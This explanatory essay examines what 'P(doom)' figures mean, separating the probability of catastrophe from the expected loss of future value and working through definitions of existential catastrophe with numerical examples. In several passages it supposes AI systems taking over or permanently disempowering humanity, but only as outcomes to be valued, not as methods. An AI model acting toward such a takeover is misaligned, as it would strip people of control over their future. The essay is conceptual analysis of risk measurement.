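# Probability of catastrophe and expected loss of future value: two readings of "doom"

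## Two meanings of a doom figure

"P(doom)", short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe for humanity. The term came into use among AI researchers and on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write it, in a 2009 comment. Newspapers began using it in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, and interviewers now routinely ask heads of AI companies for their estimates. Published answers range from nearly 0% to above 99%.

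A doom figure can mean either the probability that a catastrophe happens or the share of the future's value that humanity stands to lose, averaged over all possible outcomes. Someone who thinks that humanity will very probably survive, but that the survivors will squander most of what they could have achieved, would give a low probability of catastrophe and a high expected loss.

### What people use the figure for

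On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. The next day, Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that questions about p(doom) were rising. By October, Harford (2026) had called the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*.

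People also use the figure as a premise in policy arguments. Even the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* grants that an estimate of 10% over a few decades would be high enough to make the issue a top priority for society. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models how high a probability of doom a benevolent social planner would tolerate in exchange for the faster growth that AI might bring. The answer depends on how bad doom would be, and therefore on what the word means.

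A probability of this kind is subjective, meaning that it expresses a degree of belief. It cannot be calculated from past cases, as an insurer calculates the risk of a house fire, because nobody has a record of past civilisations that built advanced AI. Someone who assigns an event a 10% probability would, roughly, regard odds of nine to one against it as a fair bet. Two people can assign different probabilities to the same event without either making an arithmetic error, because they have different information or weigh it differently. Growiec and Prettner cite survey work in which experts' disagreement over p(doom) stemmed partly from how many of the main safety arguments they had encountered. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating p(doom). Each estimate rests on a personal judgement about how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be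 to align and how well governments will cope.

The essay on unreliability takes this as grounds for keeping such numbers out of policy altogether. It argues that probabilities carry no authority by themselves, and that these may be only guesses that look like measurements. The objection is serious for both readings of doom. It is probably worse for the second, because a probability of catastrophe requires one uncertain judgement about one event, while an average loss requires a probability for every grade of outcome and a scale for valuing those outcomes. Better forecasting would not remove the ambiguity, because even a forecaster whose 10% predictions came true one time in ten would have to say which of the two quantities a doom figure was.

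### Extinction and existential catastrophe

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an "existential catastrophe" as an event in which intelligent life that began on Earth either dies out too early or suffers a drastic and permanent loss of its potential. The second part of his definition can include futures with billions of living people. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, or humanity might suffer permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but never regain control over most of the future, for example after AI systems take over. The first part refers to intelligent life rather than humans, so if machines outlived us and built a civilisation of great worth, humans would be extinct but there might have been no existential catastrophe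 by Bostrom's definition. An outcome can therefore be one without being the other, although most of the scenarios that people worry about are both.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as three separate endpoints. Each needs its own argument, because evidence for one may not support the others. It is much easier to show that AI could cause severe disruption than that it could kill everyone, since populations are scattered and some people might adapt. Disempowerment need not begin with a disaster, and on their definition it could happen even while people survive and prosper materially.

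### One label for several events

People use "doom" to mean different outcomes. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) defines p(doom) as the probability that AI will cause human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also counts permanent disempowerment and civilisational collapse. The speaker in a 2023 talk, *Will AI end everything?*, distinguishes AI killing all humans from AI taking control of the long-term future, so that humans never bring about the great things they hoped for. The speaker is mainly interested in the loss of control, but thinks the two questions are closely related.

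A commenter on the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* calls the label ambiguous between AI takeover, human extinction, human extinction due to AI takeover, and the loss of all value in the future. The commenter wants these separated because they may be related, but the commenter thinks the numbers for them are pretty different. On this view, "What's your P(AI takeover)?" would be a reasonable question because AI takeover is a specific event.

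A comment under another post, King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), shows how two people can misunderstand each other's figures. Alice says that her P(doom) is 90%. She means that humanity will probably lose control, and she is not especially worried that anyone will die. Bob thinks she is predicting mass death and objects that he sees no reason for AI to kill everyone. He says his own figure is 5%, a risk he considers worth taking. But Bob also expects humanity to lose control, with 95% probability, and accepts this in exchange for having AI. Alice concludes that Bob thinks disempowerment is unlikely. They agree almost exactly about what will happen, but they never discuss their disagreement about whether disempowerment is an acceptable trade.

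Two people may also report the same figure, such as 30%, but have different outcomes in mind. One imagines AI systems wiping out the human population, and the other imagines a slow transfer of power in which nobody dies. In the second scenario, everyone who is ever born might live very well, but humanity never gets to use most of the resources within its reach. Whether that is a tragedy depends on how much one cares about people who could have had good lives but are never born. Measures that would prevent the killing might do nothing to prevent the transfer of power.

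King, who wants people concerned about AI risk to drop the term, adds that the deadline and the conditions vary too. The figure might be the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200 years. It might instead be the chance that, if someone builds AI of human-level generality, everyone dies shortly afterward, or the same chance for AI far beyond human ability. People who disagree about the five-to-ten-year figure may really be arguing over whether present methods can produce such systems, while those who disagree about the figure for AI far beyond human ability may be arguing over whether anyone can align it.

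Even careful writers sometimes lose a forecast's original deadline when they restate it. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's sentence in full, with its ten-year horizon, and a few lines later restates it as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. Writers can also change the event being forecast. Growiec and Prettner report the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave that figure for existential catastrophe over the following hundred years. He defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which people could survive.

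Whether a figure has a deadline affects what can change it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander concludes that an international pause in AI development would mostly postpone the danger, perhaps for centuries. His own P(doom) has no deadline, so delay alone doesn't lower it, which is one reason he doesn't reduce the figure much for a possible pause. A ten-year figure like Hubinger's would drop sharply if governments agreed to a twenty-year pause, even if the catastrophe still happened later.

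For readers who are comfortable with probability, King recommends naming the exact class of future events. This is good advice, and it would have prevented Alice and Bob's misunderstanding. But it does not work for the second meaning of a doom figure, because an average loss is not the probability of any event.

### The two readings in symbols

The second meaning uses expected value, which is calculated by multiplying each value an uncertain quantity might take by its probability and adding up the products. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This is 0.001 multiplied by a world population of a little over eight billion. The mathematicians' work would either save everyone who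 would have died or make no difference, and the eight million is an average of those outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The average is useful for comparing this project with others.

Gowers counts the lives of people now alive, whereas a doom figure on the second reading counts value over the whole future. This value is measured on a scale where 100% is the value of the best feasible future, meaning a future near the very top of what one thinks could happen. Let $L$ be the share of the best feasible future's value that humanity loses. Then $L = 0$ if things go as well as they feasibly can, $L = 0.5$ if the future is worth half the best feasible one, $L = 1$ if it is worth nothing, and $L > 1$ if it contains more bad than good. Nobody knows which future will come about, so $L$ has a probability distribution, which the two readings summarise differently.

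The binary reading is the *probability of catastrophe*. One picks a cut-off $t$, the share of value that must go before an outcome counts as a catastrophe, and reports

$$P(L \ge t).$$

The graded reading is the *expected loss*. It has no cut-off, and one reports the average

$$E[L] = \sum_i p_i L_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possible future and $L_i$ is the share of value lost in it.

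Now take a person who sees only two possibilities. There is a 10% chance that humanity goes extinct and leaves nothing of value behind, so that $L = 1$. There is a 90% chance that humanity survives and goes on to a future worth half the best feasible one, so that $L = 0.5$. The probability of extinction is 10%, and 10% is also the probability of catastrophe for any cut-off above one half. The expected loss is

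$$E[L] = 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55,$$

or 55%. Ten of those 55 percentage points come from extinction, and the other 45 from futures in which humanity survives. This person can say "10%" or "55%" without any change of opinion about what is going to happen.

A listener who heard only "my P(doom) is 55%" would almost certainly think the speaker considers human extinction more likely than not, as some people do. Suppose a second person gives extinction a 55% chance and expects the best feasible future otherwise. The expected loss is again 55%, but the second person thinks extinction is more than five times as likely as the first person does, and expects any survivors to do twice as well. The expected loss alone doesn't distinguish these views. The probability of extinction does, but it leaves out the 45 points that the first person expects to lose in futures where humanity survives.

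Both figures are in fact averages, and they differ only in how they score partial losses. Let $\mathbf{1}[L \ge t]$ be a score that equals 1 when the loss reaches the cut-off and 0 when it does not. Then

$$P(L \ge t) = E\big[\mathbf{1}[L \ge t]\big].$$

With the cut-off at 90%, a future that loses 89% of its value scores 0 on the binary reading, and one that loses 91% scores 1, the same as extinction. On the graded reading, they score 0.89 and 0.91.

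The wording of a question does not always make clear which of the two is meant. In 2021 the researcher Rob Bensinger sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and the post on Yudkowsky's complaint reproduces its two questions. Both ask for the chance that the future turns out "drastically less" valuable than it might have been, the first because people did too little technical safety research and the second because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended. Each answer is a probability of catastrophe, since the respondent estimates how likely an event is, though the mention of value may suggest an expected loss. The word "drastically" serves as the cut-off $t$ but gives no number for it.

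### "Will happen" and "already inevitable"

A further ambiguity has nothing to do with cut-offs or averages. "The probability of doom" normally means the probability that a bad outcome will happen. It can also suggest the probability that we are doomed, in the sense that the bad outcome will follow whatever anyone does from now on. The second probability can never exceed the first, since whatever is inevitable also happens, and it may be much smaller. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that catastrophe is already unavoidable, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it is still avoidable. The probability that it happens is then

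$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.20 = 0.24.$$

At 24% this person sounds gloomy, but only 5 of the 24 points are beyond anyone's power to change.

An outcome can also become inevitable well before it happens. Alexander defines a "point of no return" as the point after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. The AI might be able to do so at once, or AI might control so much of government and the economy that people could no longer coordinate to change course. Daily life might look quite normal the day after this point. Before that point, the outcome can still depend on what people choose, even if the probability of catastrophe is very high.

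Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI-risk writer whose thread the LessWrong post reproduces, objects that one wants "action-conditional doom", the probability of doom given that people take a particular course of action. The post suggests splitting the figure at least once, into the chance of doom if someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques, and the chance all things considered, which also accounts for how competently humanity will respond. Expected loss can be split in the same way. For a course of action $a$, one can report $P(L \ge t \mid a)$ or $E[L \mid a]$. The person in the worked case, who expects a loss of 55% on the present course, might expect 30% on a better one.

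## Where the line for catastrophe falls

Anyone who reports a probability of catastrophe uses a cut-off $t$ between a disappointing future and a ruined one, but most people never state theirs. The invented distribution below shows how much the probability can depend on $t$, with values given as fractions of the best feasible future's value.

| Outcome | Value | Share lost | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
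| Extinction | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| AI takeover that leaves humans one star system | 0.001 | 99.9% | 10% |
| Permanent dictatorship | 0.3 | 70% | 20% |
| Mediocre free future | 0.45 | 55% | 40% |
| Best feasible future | 1 | 0% | 20% |

Someone who holds these beliefs and counts only extinction as doom will report a probability of 10%. If the cut-off is a loss of 90% of future value, the takeover also counts and the figure rises to 20%. Lowering the cut-off to 60% adds the dictatorship and gives 40%. Lowering it to 50% adds the mediocre free future and gives 80%. The expected loss stays at about 56% because it has no cut-off.

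One person with one set of beliefs can therefore truthfully answer 10% or 80%. The probability of catastrophe doubles when the cut-off moves from 60% to 50%, because the most likely outcome loses 55%, but it is the same for every cut-off from just above 70% to 99.9%. A vague cut-off does no harm where hardly any probability lies near it. For this person, "a drastic loss" would be clear enough if everybody took it to mean somewhere between 75% and 99%, but useless if some people took it to mean half.

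### Extinction as the line

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves first considers the simplest definition, that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. She finds two faults in it. Humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the definition has to specify early extinction. The boundary of the species also has no moral importance in itself. If our descendants evolved into a different species, or other beings replaced us, this need not be a catastrophe as long as they were as intelligent and as sentient as we are. It also would not be a catastrophe if Earth became uninhabitable after people had settled happily on other planets.

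Greaves's corrected version is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Bostrom's definition omits the word "sentient", which matters for AI. If machines that felt nothing replaced us, intelligent life would continue but sentient life of our kind would not. Greaves adds that even this need not be a catastrophe if the machines went on to create many other beings with good lives.

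Extinction is the easiest line to apply, but it leaves out outcomes that seem about as bad. Greaves's examples include a nuclear war or pandemic whose few survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people Earth can support. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, describe a totalitarian regime that takes control of Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts thousands of years, until a supervolcano erupts, harvests fail and nobody survives. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord want to be able to call the takeover the catastrophe, because humanity had lost nearly everything it could have hoped for long before the eruption.

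### A large share of value

Greaves's next definition replaces extinction with the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value by how much the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly, so extinction is the benchmark for other disasters. This works only if early extinction would be enormously bad, which she assumes for simplicity. She notes that some moral theories deny this and that their adherents would need a different benchmark.

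This definition is "ex post", meaning that it depends on how things actually turn out. It is the closest of her definitions to the condition $L \ge t$. People living through an event may therefore be unable to tell whether it was an existential catastrophe. If a dictatorship took over the world and seemed certain to last, observers would naturally call that an existential catastrophe, but they would be wrong if it collapsed ten years later and humanity recovered.

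Trivial acts can also count as existential catastrophes on this definition. Suppose you help somebody across the road. This slightly changes when various people meet, and so which children are born, and a century later a descendant of one of those children founds a permanent world dictatorship. Your help qualifies because it brought about the loss of most of the future's value. Greaves thinks this is arguably a little strange but perhaps harmless, since nobody could have foreseen it and failing to help might equally have led to disaster. One could exclude such cases by requiring a reasonably predictable route from the event to the loss. She points out that this requirement comes close to defining catastrophe by what people could expect at the time, and that it may be more natural to define it that way directly.

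### A large share of expected value

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as any event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. They were trying to handle the case of a dictatorship from which humanity has a slight chance of escaping. Bostrom's definition requires permanent destruction of potential, so it's unclear whether this dictatorship qualifies. Excluding it seems wrong, because we should try to avoid it for the same reasons as any other existential catastrophe. But if we include it and humanity then escapes, the loss wasn't permanent.

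On Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, the takeover is a catastrophe whatever happens next. If the future was worth 0.5 in expectation, and the dictatorship leaves a 1% chance of getting this back and otherwise nothing, expected value falls to 0.005, a loss of 99%. If the chance of escape later disappears, they would count that as a second existential catastrophe, even though it removes only the remaining 0.005 on the original scale. If humanity escapes, expected value jumps, and they call this an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better.

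Greaves makes the idea exact. Let $E[V]$ be the expected value of the future given the evidence one has, $E[V_C]$ its expected value on the supposition that event $C$ happens, and $E[V_X]$ its expected value on the supposition that humanity goes immediately and painlessly extinct. Then $C$ is an existential catastrophe if

$$E[V] - E[V_C] > \alpha\,\big(E[V] - E[V_X]\big).$$

The left side is the fall in expected value that $C$ causes. The bracket on the right is the fall that extinction would cause, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of this that $C$ must reach. Greaves suggests that $\alpha$ might be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. She doesn't mind that the choice is arbitrary, since the concept is vague in the same way.

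The cut-off $t$ applies to an outcome's value relative to the best feasible future, whereas $\alpha$ applies to its value relative to what one expected beforehand. In the invented distribution, $E[V]$ is about 0.44 and extinction is worth 0, so with $\alpha$ at 50%, an event must bring expected value below 0.22 to qualify as a catastrophe. The takeover does so easily. The dictatorship doesn't qualify, because it brings expected value down only to 0.3, a fall of about 32%. The mediocre free future, at 0.45, is very slightly better than expected, so it doesn't qualify either. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 20%, whereas setting $t$ at 50% gave 80%. Raising $\alpha$ to 90% leaves the probability at 20%, because the takeover still qualifies.

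If extinction is worth 0 and an outcome will certainly be worth $v$, the inequality reduces to

$$v < (1-\alpha)\,E[V].$$

The less someone expects from the future, the worse an outcome has to be to count as an existential catastrophe. If a pessimist's expected value is only 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 50%, only outcomes worth less than 0.05 are existential catastrophes. The permanent dictatorship, at 0.3, would triple the pessimist's expected value. Greaves defines an existential eucatastrophe as an event that raises expected value by an amount comparable to its existing level or greater, so the pessimist would have to count the dictatorship as one. This may be the right way to describe good and bad news, but it is a strange use of "doom". Two people who agree about how good every future would be could disagree about which ones are catastrophes, only because one of them expects less from the future.

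The definition is still binary, even though it uses expected value. With $\alpha$ at 50%, an event that destroys 49% of expected value doesn't qualify as a catastrophe, while one that destroys 51% counts the same as extinction.

### Bad events and bad news

Greaves illustrates a difficulty with the phrase "on the supposition that" using a case she calls Secret Lock-in. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. People organise a resistance and reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows. If the public later discovers this, is the discovery an existential catastrophe?

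It would be on the usual way of updating probabilities, called conditioning, in which one asks what to expect having learned that the event has happened. Say that the resistance thinks there is a 20% chance that the regime is permanent, and that the future is worth 0.01 if it is and 0.5 if it isn't. Expected value is

$$0.2 \times 0.01 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.402.$$

Conditional on the discovery, it falls by more than 97%, to 0.01. But the harm came with the takeover, and the discovery only made the public aware of it.

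Greaves therefore prefers counterfactual imaging, in which we consider what would follow if the event happened and change only what the event would cause. Discovering that a regime is permanent does not make it permanent, so in the calculation above, the chance of permanence stays at 20%, expected value stays at 0.402, and the discovery is not a catastrophe. In some of the imagined worlds, the regime is not permanent and people have found convincing but misleading evidence that it is. Some decision theorists use the same operation to separate what an action causes from what it merely indicates.

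She grants that someone could accept the other verdict without acting foolishly, because there is plausibly no way to make this bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. But her preference seems right for forecasts. A forecaster asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe in a given decade would not want to count a decade in which people merely learned about an earlier catastrophe.

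She uses evidential probabilities, which express how strongly a person's evidence supports each possibility. This also creates a problem for catastrophes that people already know about. If a permanent dictatorship had begun in 2010 and everyone had known about it since, supposing in 2023 that it had happened would not change any probabilities, so it would not count as a catastrophe relative to 2023. She suggests that one possible answer is to judge the event by the evidence available before it occurred.

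Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind instead. An existential catastrophe then happens when the objective chance of a good future collapses, whether or not anyone knows. This reading also handles Secret Lock-in, but it requires choosing which science supplies the chances. If the basic laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future always had probability 1, and no event could lower the chance of a good one. Higher-level theories of politics or psychology allow chances between 0 and 1, as when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. But these theories may disagree about what the chances are.

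Greaves's preferred definition adds that the loss must be permanent. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all for their whole lives, after which the world returns to normal. The loss of value could be as great as from extinction. She thinks we may want to exclude such cases anyway, to focus on realistic ones, in which the whole future goes worse.

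### Destroying "potential"

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord sorts existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives "with little or no value". All three destroy what he calls humanity's "longterm potential".

Greaves considers three meanings of "potential". The first is the value of the best future that is still possible. On this meaning, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape would destroy no potential, because the best future would still be possible. The second is the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can from now on. She objects that this leaves out many of the feared scenarios, because they are ones in which humanity fails to act well. The third is expected value itself, and she concludes that using that term directly would be less confusing.

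Her argument shows how best to repair the word's definition, but people who use the word may not all mean it that way. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that Bostrom's definition compares us with the most optimistic potential we could reach, so failing to achieve something wonderful counts as a catastrophe. Someone who thinks this way may regard the mediocre free future as a tragedy even though it is slightly better than expected.

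Defining catastrophe by lost potential also leaves open how much must be lost. In a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied existential risk, Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague but adds that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". The second of these two conditions is much stricter. The mediocre free future meets only the first, since humanity loses most of its potential, but the 45% that remains is not "very little". Convergence Analysis proposes writing "the vast majority" into the definition and calling smaller lasting losses "non-existential trajectory changes", but warns that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant.

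Ord argues that if humanity could do far better than it does now, then anything that permanently locked in today's conditions would be an existential catastrophe. One example is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress. He compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the long-term result may be disastrous.

### From "drastic" to 99.999%

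Bostrom's first paper on the subject, *Existential Risks* (2002), covers more than extinction. It sorts the disasters into four kinds. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In "crunches", human life continues but never develops into a posthuman civilisation, by which he means a society of beings with much greater abilities and longer lives than ours. "Shrieks" are futures in which some form of posthumanity arises but is "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". In "whimpers", a posthuman civilisation gradually evolves until the things we value have disappeared or survive only to a "minuscule degree".

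"Extremely narrow" and "minuscule" suggest a cut-off well above 90%. The takeover that leaves humans one star system would probably qualify. Bostrom gives a repressive world government as an example of a shriek, but he means one that realises only a very small part of what is good, so a dictatorship worth 0.3 would presumably be too valuable to count. He admits that identifying shrieks requires first deciding what is desirable. If it were very important that people alive today live to enjoy the posthuman world, even a smooth transition eighty years from now could be a shriek, because almost all of them would have died by then.

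*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, gives a numerical cut-off. It separates the chance of surviving this century from the value of the future if we do. MacAskill and Trammell define failing to survive as something happening by 2100 that essentially guarantees a future of near-zero value. They count a future as near zero if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, and they place the best feasible future at the 99.99th centile of one's probability distribution over value.

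They considered requiring a value of exactly zero. Under that definition, preventing an AI takeover would count as improving the future rather than helping humanity survive, because from many moral perspectives a future run by misaligned AI is very unlikely to be worth nothing at all. Allowing a small margin keeps the term close to how people already use it, including people who follow Bostrom's maxipok rule and try only to make existential catastrophe less likely.

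However, a margin around zero excludes futures far below zero. Read literally, the definition would count humanity as having "survived" into a future of immense suffering worth −50%. MacAskill and Trammell notice a related problem. If worthless AI spread through space and displaced aliens who would have used the resources well, the effect of Earth-originating life would be very negative, but this too would technically be survival. They reply that the definition no longer serves its purpose in that case, and they propose measuring value from a different baseline. A simpler remedy for a doom figure is the one-sided condition $L \ge 0.999$, which includes every future worse than nothing.

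A commenter on LessWrong goes further and usually counts only a loss of more than 99.999% of humanity's potential as a catastrophe. The commenter argues that a future with only 1% of that potential could still be unbelievably good, and that we shouldn't call it a catastrophe merely because it could have been far better. At the other extreme, Bensinger, discussing the survey he ran, thought that losing 10% of our potential would count as a catastrophe under Bostrom's original wording.

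On the invented distribution, the 10% cut-off gives a probability of catastrophe of 80%. MacAskill and Trammell's cut-off gives 20%, counting the takeover because it lies exactly on their line, and the 99.999% cut-off excludes the takeover and gives 10%. These last two cut-offs differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point of value, but one probability is double the other because of the takeover, a future in which humans might live well around one star for billions of years while AI systems have everything else.

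### Whether such futures are "existential"

Many people object to calling that future an existential catastrophe, because a civilisation that lasts for billions of years still exists, however little it achieves. Similarly, a war is existential for a country if it could destroy the country, and it would be odd to use the word for a war that only slowed its growth. Critics of the broad definition add that how long people will survive and how well they will live are separate questions, and that using a single term for both encourages us to confuse them.

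Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint about the word "existential". She replies that if the complaint is right, we should rename the broader concept, but we would still need to define it. She also suggests that the broader concept does concern existence, that of a flourishing future for humanity. She keeps the word for continuity with earlier writing.

The first reply is convincing. The second applies too widely, because the loss of anything good could be called a threat to that thing's existence. Neither reply answers the worry about conflating two questions, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice to say "extinction risk" whenever that is what one means helps with it. The person with the invented distribution could report a 10% chance of extinction and a further 10% chance that AI takes almost everything and leaves people alive. A listener would then understand the forecast without having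 to agree on whether the second outcome deserves the word.

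## How the share of value lost is measured

The expected loss of 56% in the invented distribution does not depend on a cut-off, but it does depend on a scale. Someone has to decide which future is worth 0%, which is worth 100%, and how good all the others are by comparison. If $v$ is the value of a possible future, $z$ the value at the bottom of the scale and $m$ the value at the top, the share lost is

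$$L = \frac{m - v}{m - z}.$$

The invented distribution had $z = 0$ and $m = 1$, so $L = 1 - v$. Two people with the same forecast and the same moral views will report different losses if they choose different values of $z$ or $m$. People who agree on $z$ and $m$ may still disagree about $v$, usually because they disagree about what makes a future good.

### The zero point

Greaves measures the value of our future by how much better or worse it would be than immediate, painless extinction, which therefore has a value of zero. Anything that would happen either way cancels out, such as the pleasant lives of aliens we never meet. Our effects on animals do not cancel out, so she includes them.

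Taking a difference also lets Greaves talk about fractions of the future's value without assuming that the universe has a natural zero of goodness. We may know from a theory of value how much better one outcome is than another without knowing which outcome is worth nothing. Similarly, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, but the rise from 10°C to 20°C is half the rise from 10°C to 30°C, and this is also true in Fahrenheit. In the same way, $L$ stays the same if we add a constant to $v$, $z$ and $m$, or multiply all three by a positive constant.

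Writing for Forethought, MacAskill and Trammell also give extinction a value of 0, but by extinction they mean the total extinction of Earth-originating life. This definition matters if a pandemic kills every human but spares other species. Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and they think it more likely than not that another species would eventually develop a civilisation.

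Suppose this prospect makes human extinction worth 0.3 on a scale where the extinction of all Earth's life is worth 0. The permanent dictatorship in the invented distribution is also worth 0.3 on that scale, so it loses 70% of the best feasible future's value. If zero is instead set at the extinction of humans alone, the dictatorship loses 100%, because it is no better than giving another species a chance. The same change raises the loss in the mediocre free future from 55% to 79%, even though the judgments of how good these futures would be stay the same.

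### The 100% mark

People could reasonably put at least three futures at the top of the scale. MacAskill and Trammell use the best feasible future. Someone worried about AI in particular might use the future they expect if AI goes well. Greaves uses the future one expects today, with all the risks averaged in, when she asks whether an event destroys a large fraction of expected value.

The table applies each mark to the invented distribution. "AI goes well" means humanity avoids both extinction and takeover, and 0.55 is the average value of the three remaining futures.

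| 100% mark | Value of the mark | Loss in the mediocre free future | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 55% | 56% |
| Future expected if AI goes well | 0.55 | 18% | 20% |
| Future expected today | 0.44 | −2% | 0% |

The mediocre free future loses more than half its value by the first benchmark, loses less than a fifth by the second, and gains slightly by the third.

The second mark turns the expected loss back into a probability of catastrophe. Let $q$ be the chance that AI goes badly, and suppose that the bad outcomes are worth nothing. If $m$ is the value one expects when AI goes well, the expected value of the future is $(1-q)m$, and the expected loss is

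$$1 - \frac{(1-q)\,m}{m} = q.$$

In the table, this share is 20%, the combined probability of extinction and takeover. The person may still think that survivors will waste nearly half of what they could have achieved, but the 20% doesn't include that loss because the benchmark already accounts for it.

If the third benchmark, today's expectation, is used, everyone's expected loss is zero because the expected future is being compared with itself. This benchmark is sensible for measuring the loss from a particular event, such as a coup, but it cannot produce an overall doom figure. Only a benchmark near the best feasible future can capture the loss that the graded reading is meant to measure.

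That mark has a weakness too. It is the 99.99th centile of a person's own probability distribution, so it depends on very unlikely futures. Suppose the person comes to believe there is a 1 in 20,000 chance of a future ten times as good as the best one in the distribution, perhaps because computers can support far more wellbeing than anyone had supposed. This future lies above the 99.99th centile, so the mark doesn't change and the expected loss is still 56%. If the chance rises to 1 in 5,000, the new future becomes the mark. Every other future is now worth a tenth as much as before, relative to the mark, and the expected loss rises to about 96%, even though the probability of the new future has risen by less than 0.02 percentage points. With a smooth distribution the expected loss would change gradually, but it would still be sensitive to guesses about extremely good futures.

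### Futures worse than extinction

A future worth −0.5 on this scale has a loss of 150%. How far below zero can a future go?

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which argues against making the prevention of existential catastrophe the sole priority, describes a "Common-sense Infernotopia" in which all the Solar System's resources support a huge number of beings who live very long lives in excruciating suffering. A decision-maker can let this happen, or can build a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly before the suffering starts or make the hell ten times as large. Forethought finds it at least fairly plausible that the technology is worth building only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. This implies that ten times as many sufferers would be ten times as bad. However bad a hell already is, it seems one could always make it twice as bad by making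 it much bigger.

Very bad futures can dominate an expected loss even if they are improbable. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1, and someone gives that best future a 99% chance and a future worth −60 a 1% chance. The second future loses 6,100%, so the expected loss is $0.01 \times 61 = 0.61$, or 61%. Someone who gives extinction a 61% chance and the best feasible future a 39% chance has the same expected loss. Capping each outcome's loss at 100% would reduce the first person's figure to 1%, but it would also treat a future full of suffering as no worse than extinction, which hardly anyone believes.

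An expected loss above 100% means the person expects the future to be worse than extinction. If they also maximise expected value, they ought to prefer painless extinction to the present course. Greaves mentions people whose views point this way. Some think our harm to other species makes early human extinction an improvement, and others give reducing suffering a very strong priority over increasing happiness. A doom figure of 120% from such a person would be coherent, though most listeners would take it for a mistake.

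### Civilisations that might take our place

Assigning extinction a value of zero counts everything humanity would do with the resources within its reach as humanity's contribution. This overstates that contribution if someone else would have used those resources in humanity's absence. MacAskill and Trammell estimate that if no intelligent life from Earth settled our part of the universe, the chance that aliens would do so is perhaps about even.

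Their adjustment begins with $f^*$, the value of the best feasible future before we consider aliens, and $f$, the value that one expects. Let $A$ be the fraction of our resources that aliens would use, in expectation, if Earth-originating life were absent. They make three simplifying assumptions. If we meet the aliens, the two sides split the resources that both would have used evenly. Both sides put resources to equally valuable uses, in expectation. Value is also linear in resources, so that twice the resources produce twice the value. The aliens then lose $A/2$ of the resources to us. They would have created value worth $fA/2$ with these, so we should subtract it from our contribution. The expected value of the future as a share of the best feasible one becomes

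$$F = \frac{f - fA/2}{f^* - fA/2}.$$

The formula subtracts the same amount from the numerator and the denominator, and $f$ is smaller than $f^*$, so $F$ must fall. For the person with the invented distribution, $f = 0.44$ and $f^* = 1$. If $A$ is one half, then $F$ is $0.33/0.89$, or about 37%, and the expected loss rises from 56% to 63%. The formula leaves out the contested resources that we fail to get. Counting these too, on the same assumptions, would raise the loss to about 66%.

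*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on how much of the universe humanity might keep after building advanced AI, offers some support for assuming an even split. A superintelligence would probably reach the limits of technology long before it had colonised everything in reach, so neither it nor the aliens would have better technology when their territories met. The assumption that both would put their shares to equally valuable uses is harder to defend, because we know nothing about what aliens would want.

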